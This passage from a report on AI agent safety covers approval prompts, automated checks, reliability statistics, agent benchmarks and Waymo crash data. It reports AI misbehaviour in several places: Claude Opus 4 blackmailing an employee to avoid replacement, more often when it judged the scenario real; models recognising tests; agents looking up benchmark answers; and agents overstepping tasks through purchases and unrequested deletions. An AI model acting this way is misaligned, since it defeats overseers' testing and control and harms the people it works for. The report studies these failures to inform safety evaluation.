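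| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes appeared at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, unnoticed errors were typically false statements in finished documents, such as the invented references in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. At high autonomy, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

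Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list. An approval step can also fail if the agent skips it, inherits the authority of the person meant to give approval, or has a reviewer who approves everything.

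This conclusion is plausible, but the incidents only illustrate it. Testing it would require giving the same model the same task under different arrangements, as Wang and colleagues propose. The counts also don't show how common each failure is, because the collections favour severe cases, consumer products and reports in English. They rarely include failures that a supervisor caught in time, so they can't show how often supervision succeeds. Most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of other changes in the technology.

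The search also missed relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of modes is more trustworthy than the counts. But the researchers built that list from a sample of mostly low-autonomy cases, and it may reflect those cases.

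### What happens to approval prompts

A company can give its supervisors time by having an agent ask before it acts. The action then waits for as long as the person needs, but the person may approve it without thinking. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

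There is better evidence that people stop reading permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Only 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so actual behaviour may be worse.

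To test whether human supervisors stop dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

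The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own data may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. Still, these two factors alone can't easily explain such a large gap. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, but would have caught about 16 if human and automated errors had been independent. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

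Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information needed for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

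Users who approve less often may still be supervising. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during their work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often but also interrupt it more. According to notes on the same research at jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20 to over 40 per cent of sessions, and interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Watching for trouble may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, but it gives no protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

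### Asking less often

One remedy is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans, though some rejections will reflect taste rather than safety. People reviewing a plan also can't see steps that the agent adds later. A plan for the routine task that led to the PocketOS deletion would probably have looked harmless.

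Approval at a few points during the task can catch such changes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents that paused for confirmation at points chosen by a model of how long it would take to find and repair an error. These pauses cut the time per task by 13.5 per cent compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. But the method is designed to save time, so it might not pause before a step that is unlikely to go wrong but would be disastrous if it did.

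Another approach is to ask for approval only before actions that are irreversible or otherwise serious. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking users to confirm such actions and generally favoring drafts, dry runs and deletions that users can reverse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that users don't automatically pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer of them.

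Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

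| | Every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with its own rules received far fewer prompts than the first group but blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But across the three groups, people approved 45 of 107 requests to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked the agent to do. The simulation involved no real money or files, and the conditions differed in several ways, so Yan's results don't show exactly why the rules performed badly.

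In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people approved nearly half of them. An automated detector protects much less if it prompts a person for approval than if it blocks the action.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has proposed that automated checks be stricter when an action has higher stakes or is harder to reverse. An agent editing a draft would need little checking, but the system would check a payment or a deletion closely and might stop it. Claude Code's automated check works partly like this. It allows most routine edits inside a project and blocks actions it classifies as destructive or irreversible, after which the agent usually looks for a safer method. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

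Such checks also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warns that the check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

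Of these remedies, automatic blocking has the best evidence for fast and frequent actions, while plan approval is better for checking whether the agent has understood the task. Human review is most valuable for the few irreversible actions that remain, but only if the approval prompt describes the action's effect instead of the command, as a dry-run report does.

### When supervision only assigns blame

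The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert objects that this blames her despite the evidence against the company. The NTSB's finding is defensible, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention, and blaming one operator doesn't protect pedestrians when another stops watching the road.

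An approval prompt can have the same effect. It records that a named person agreed to the action, even if that person had already answered fifty prompts and could not tell what the command would do. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a supervisor's sense of control does not indicate how much protection the supervisor provides.

Human supervision is an effective safeguard when harm builds up slowly or the action waits for approval, the supervisor can see evidence of a problem, and the stop control works. An employee who reviews each day's refunds can stop a faulty customer-service agent after one day's losses, and an editor can reject a bad draft before publication. Supervision offers little protection against a deletion that takes seconds, a defect that passes every visible check, or a rare dangerous request among hundreds of routine ones. These cases require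 limits on the agent's permissions, automatic blocking and a way to undo its actions.

A company can measure how well its staff catch dangerous requests by inserting harmless imitations and counting how many they refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. If staff refuse one in seven, the rest of the system's design has to protect against the six they approve.

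## How much testing would show that catastrophic failures are rare?

If supervisors miss most dangerous actions, how often a system attempts one matters a great deal. A developer can estimate this by running the system many times and counting its failures. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, most tests end without any, and the developer has to work out how much can be concluded from that.

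### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent has a probability *p* of failing catastrophically on each task. If the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without such a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean tasks, the developer wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

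(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 per cent of tasks. Stronger claims quickly become expensive, even for a developer who can run 1,000 tests a day:

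| Highest failure rate claimed | Clean tasks needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

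A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A developer who planned 3,000 tests to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 tests, and saw one failure, would need about 4,700 tests in total. The developer cannot fix the fault and keep the old count, because the repaired agent is different software.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the software does not change, and that the test conditions match those of real use. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. If a developer tests 100 requests in 30 wordings each, an agent that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too. The 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would support an upper bound of only 3 per cent on the failure rate.

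Software changes weaken the evidence from testing just as much, because each new version needs testing again. A company that runs 1,000 tests a day but replaces the model every month can run only about 30,000 tests on each version, so testing alone cannot show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that to match real use, testers must draw cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in their true proportions. Haphazard use does not achieve this. Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each test passed, called a test oracle. An oracle that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 tests would raise about 3,000 in 3 million tests, and someone would have to investigate them all.

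### Road deaths

The best-known application of this arithmetic to AI is *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, which the RAND Corporation published in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

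Even this test is harsh on good cars. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would expect three deaths in that distance, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far the cars would have to drive if some crashes were bound to happen:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
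|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, so the test itself would be disastrous. If a car really is 20 per cent better, a test over the distance in the last row has an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If the car were only 5 per cent better, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. The comparison is also based on a fixed human death rate, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994.

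The table is much more encouraging for crashes and injuries, because test drives of a few million miles can provide some evidence about how often they happen. But a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid minor collisions and still make rare mistakes at high speed. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 275 million miles, largely in public service. Kalra and Paddock's argument was about proving safety before release, and they recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

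### The case against relying on tests

Two papers had already made the general argument in 1993, when aircraft makers were giving software more and more control of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one.

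Extrapolating from earlier failure rates may not let a developer avoid this wait. In this method, programmers remove each fault that testers find, and a curve fitted to the falling failure rates predicts when the software will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a real program, whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as faults were removed. The curve predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, but the last of these would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

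Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent errors first, so later testing has to find faults that cause errors less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

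Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record predicts if the observer starts with no opinion about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and a 1 in 1,001 chance of another million.

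A developer's good track record isn't enough either. If a method has produced adequate software in all of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a good method and a test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but thought this was still far too little. They concluded that nobody could yet validate complex software to such high levels of reliability.

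*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although its guidance notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their work after two decades and found its message still valid. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They argued that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so a developer with better evidence can demonstrate higher reliability.

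### Evidence from before the test

Airliners meet very demanding targets even though their makers do not test them for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the software's design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. A fairly short test is then stronger evidence than it would be for someone who started with no opinion about the software.

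Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, before testing, that a system has no dangerous faults. It then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty version would have got through those *n* hours. The same faulty version would get through 11*n* hours with probability *x*¹¹, so by Bayes' rule the chance of another 10*n* clean hours is

(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

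Nobody knows *x*, so a cautious analyst uses the value that gives the lowest chance. That value is about 0.78, and the resulting chance is 96 per cent. An observer with no prior opinion would have put it at only 9 per cent. The cautious analyst's method is called conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst uses only prior beliefs that the evidence can support and assumes the worst about everything else.

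Zhao, Robu and Flynn applied a form of this method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared the method's results with Kalra and Paddock's. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

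The result depends mostly on that condition. In the example, the engineers could have predicted 10*n* clean hours with at least 95 per cent confidence before testing, so the test added about one percentage point. If they had initially been only 50 per cent confident, the cautious answer would have been 60 per cent. A developer who overrates its design will therefore get a reassuring result from almost any clean test.

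Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, a way to build up the necessary evidence over time. A new system has few copies in its first year, so its makers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation. With strong prior evidence, 10,000 hours of testing could support that confidence, and a failure-free first year then becomes evidence for the second. Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that starts from tests alone, but he accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. The earliest users still bear more risk than later ones, and the makers have to start the argument again if an update changes the software significantly.

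The prior evidence is hard to get for a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned system's inner workings well enough, and no one could be 95 per cent confident that a model is free of faults when it makes visible mistakes every day. The method is more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as a program that checks each deletion.

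### Choosing hard cases and simulating them

Miles driven on an empty road usually reveal little about a car's worst mistakes, so testers can save effort by seeking out the situations in which a failure is most likely. Pan and colleagues describe several ways to do this with AI systems, such as feeding in misleading data, injecting errors or making the surroundings more difficult.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises on one trip in 100,000, and testers stage it 3,000 times without a failure. By the rule of three, the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 such situations. The risk from this source is then at most

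(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 100 million trips

Ordinary driving would have taken 300 million trips to support the same claim. But the testers must know how often the situation arises. If it actually arises once in 10,000 trips, the risk could be ten times higher than they think. They must also have thought of every important situation. If another arises once in a million trips and always makes the car fail, the true risk is a hundred times higher than the calculated bound, and repeating the first situation will never reveal the problem. Overlooking a situation is the more worrying weakness, because careful hazard analyses have missed a large share of the incidents that later occurred.

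Simulation can make each test faster. Butler and Finelli saw that this could work for a system that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. They excluded flight computers, which process about ten inputs a second and can't usefully run much faster than in real life. A company's database agent might qualify. If it makes one irreversible decision a day, it makes about 42 million in a billion hours of operation, so the rule of three requires 125 million tests without a failure. A thousand copies, each taking a minute per test, could finish in 87 days.

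Testing an agent on 125 million decisions would no longer take too long, but testers would have to make those decisions realistic and varied, and they would need a way to judge correctly whether the agent got each one right. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they wrote that faster computers had made enormous simulated tests possible and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the oracle, which judges each result, could be trusted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* is more hopeful about systems that engineers can simulate realistically than about cars, which interact continuously with many kinds of surroundings.

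More simulated runs don't remove doubts about the simulator. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leaves out some condition that would make the system fail once every 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate from this possibility alone is

0.001 × 0.0001 = 1 in 10 million per hour

which is a hundred times aviation's limit, however many billions of hours the simulation has run. To reduce it, engineers have to compare the simulator with the world, which brings back some of the slow testing they had hoped to avoid.

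### Proving a small part

A developer can also arrange the system so that its safety depends on a part small enough to prove correct. The rest of the system can then be merely good. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend an argument of this kind, which Littlewood had developed with Rushby. It concerns two channels, A and B, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is very reliable, while B is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Then

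P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because whether B has a fault is settled before any input arrives, so it doesn't depend on how difficult the input is. Multiplying was wrong for the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested, because those programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Suppose the database agent attempts a ruinous deletion in one task in 1,000, and a short program blocks every deletion unless a backup exists. If engineers have proved the program correct and are 99 per cent confident in the proof, the chance of a ruinous deletion is at most

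0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

It would take 300,000 tasks without a failure to show this by testing the agent and the program together, but only 3,000 to show that the agent alone meets the 1 in 1,000 figure.

The 99 per cent is the weak point because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the real one. For example, the program might correctly confirm that a backup exists even though nobody can restore it. In 2011 they were disappointed that the profession still did not record how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, since such records would show how much confidence a proof deserves. The proof also covers only the harm it describes, so a program that guards against deletions would not stop an agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger.

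Still, of the replies to the 1993 papers, this one seems the most useful for AI agents because it depends least on the model. It works best for harms that engineers can define exactly, and badly when identifying the harm takes judgement.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Tests of AI agents are a long way from any of these limits. Rabanser and colleagues, who studied reliability separately from capability, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found unclear instructions or unreliable scoring in the other 24.

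Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the data, for example by writing dates differently. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model looked for broken rules. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups, all on a scale where 1 is best. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, averaged over both benchmarks:

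| Group | What it measures | Lowest and highest of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on each attempt | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar use of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Success despite failing tools | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Success despite changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Success despite reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
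| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | More confidence in tasks it gets right | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Both combined (the Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves safety separate. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent. These ranges are hard to compare directly because a score of 0.69 has little room to rise, so it is fairer to compare how far each measure fell short of its maximum. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks fell from 83 to 20 per cent, a factor of about four, while the shortfall in reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about two. Reliability improved less than accuracy on either comparison.

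Recent models estimate their average success rate much more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA they have become no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. An agent needs this ability if a company wants it to hand over doubtful cases. The best agent scored 0.75 on this measure, where guessing would score 0.5. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when a user phrased the same request differently. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

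Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were fairly mild. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. When Rabanser and colleagues added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models to the study, accuracy jumped again, but reliability improved only a little on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study does not cover the stronger models released since then.

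An agent can score well on reliability and still perform badly. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for giving the same result each time, higher than most of the others, largely because it failed so consistently. The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, that each benchmark used only one way of connecting the model to its tools, and that the language model that judged safety makes mistakes. An early version of the study also used an incorrect consistency formula, which gave a score of zero to any task on which the five attempts did not all agree. Several readers noticed the error.

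Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind real incidents, such as the Replit deletion, before release. This is plausible for weaknesses that show up often, but the test is far too small to find rare ones. If an agent attempted each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times without a serious violation, and all 130 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the rate of serious violations. If repeated attempts at the same task add little information, the bound is nearer 12 per cent. The study measures everyday unreliability, which is worth reducing for its own sake, but an agent could score almost perfectly and still destroy a database once in a thousand tasks.

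### Why a long time horizon says little about rare failures

The evaluator METR reports a different and widely quoted measure, the time horizon. It gives models tasks that people have also done, fits a curve to the models' success rate against the time the tasks take people, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50 per cent horizon of five hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

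This is a sensible way to track capability, because a success rate near half is the easiest to measure precisely, but safety requires much higher success rates. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. Its first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, were 2 hours 42 minutes at 50 per cent and 32 minutes at 80 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a longer horizon at 50 per cent (4 hours 49 minutes) but a shorter one at 80 per cent (27 minutes).

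METR's curve has a simple form. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *t* the length of a task, then

P(success) / P(failure) = (*h* / *t*)ᵏ

where *k* shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons fix *k*, so anyone can extend the curve to 99 per cent success. The result is about 45 seconds for the OpenAI model and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. Nobody should take these figures literally, because they lie far from most of the data, and a few badly specified tasks could change them completely. But they illustrate how little a horizon of several hours reveals about the failures that matter here, and even a 99 per cent success rate allows one failure in every hundred tasks.

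Newer models have longer horizons, but the objection applies at any length. The measure also counts every failure equally. An agent that gives up after an hour and one that deletes the project both fail the task, though a company would much prefer the first.

### When a model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. That is a safer assumption for a valve than for a language model, which can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models given 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing.

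A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then acts differently. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models working for an invented company could blackmail an employee who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The gap is large, but it does not prove that the belief changed the behaviour, because something else might have caused both. The models tested are also now old.

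Agents can sometimes look up a test's answers instead of working them out. Rabanser and colleagues found that their software had shown agents file names that included the benchmark's name. In many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers, and the correct answers were also in a folder that agents could open. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version. An accuracy score that counts answers found this way would overstate how well the agent does on a customer's task, for which no website has the answer.

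The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests provide evidence, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose an agent fails catastrophically in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves safely in those. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, compared with 5 per cent for an agent that could not recognise tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer would claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the results would only support a claim that it is below 1 in 100. The developer could correct for this by running ten times as many tests, but only if they knew *r*, the share of tests the agent recognises. They cannot measure *r* directly if the model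 does not write down its suspicions, and if *r* is 1, no number of tests is enough.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work, with real file names, untidy data and ordinary requests. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. This can reveal differences in common behaviour fairly quickly, but for a failure that happens once in a million tasks, developers need records of millions of real tasks.

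## What do the records of deployed systems show?

Robotaxis come closest to having records on that scale. American regulators require robotaxi operators to report crashes, and the largest operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Several organisations collect reports of incidents involving software agents, but almost nobody records how much people use the agents.

### Waymo's own figures

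In September 2026 Waymo extended its public safety data to the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences and percentage reductions, which are enough to work out the counts and their statistical uncertainty:

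| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals allow only for chance. If the human benchmark is wrong, the true reduction could lie outside them.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own cars' mileage, so it can calculate only how often each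 of its cars crashes per mile, and it needs a human rate measured the same way. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark of crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, though some of those probably go unreported too.

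### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars had covered by the end of 2024. To account for unreported crashes, the researchers read the descriptions of robotaxi crashes that companies had sent to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, only 22 per cent would have been reported, or might have been. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

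The results varied widely between cities, and not in the same way as Waymo's own:

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Human crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Difference (IIHS) | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |

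The overall figures of 68 and 82 per cent differ mainly because the Institute's includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes that hurt someone, Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Their Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is unreliable.

San Francisco's results are harder to explain. Waymo did worse there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles in one comparison, but better than in any other city in the last column of the table. Most of the gap between the comparisons comes from their estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the Institute used the whole urban area, including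 Oakland, while Waymo's cars then drove mostly in San Francisco itself. The official mileage figures for the area also changed sharply in 2024, perhaps because of an error. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests another cause, inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco with the Institute's human rate would give a reduction of 47 per cent instead of 90. Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes per mile, but how many fewer depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

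### Disputes over the comparison

Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard, as the title of the Streetsblog USA article suggests. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that its comparison measures its cars' effect on traffic as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

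The comparison also does not fully match road conditions. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, although its own research shows that crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the Institute's study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow roads, where crashes tend to be milder. But 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may also have done more of their driving at night, when the risk is higher. Correcting for these differences would require mileage broken down by speed limit and hour, which nobody has for human drivers in these cities.

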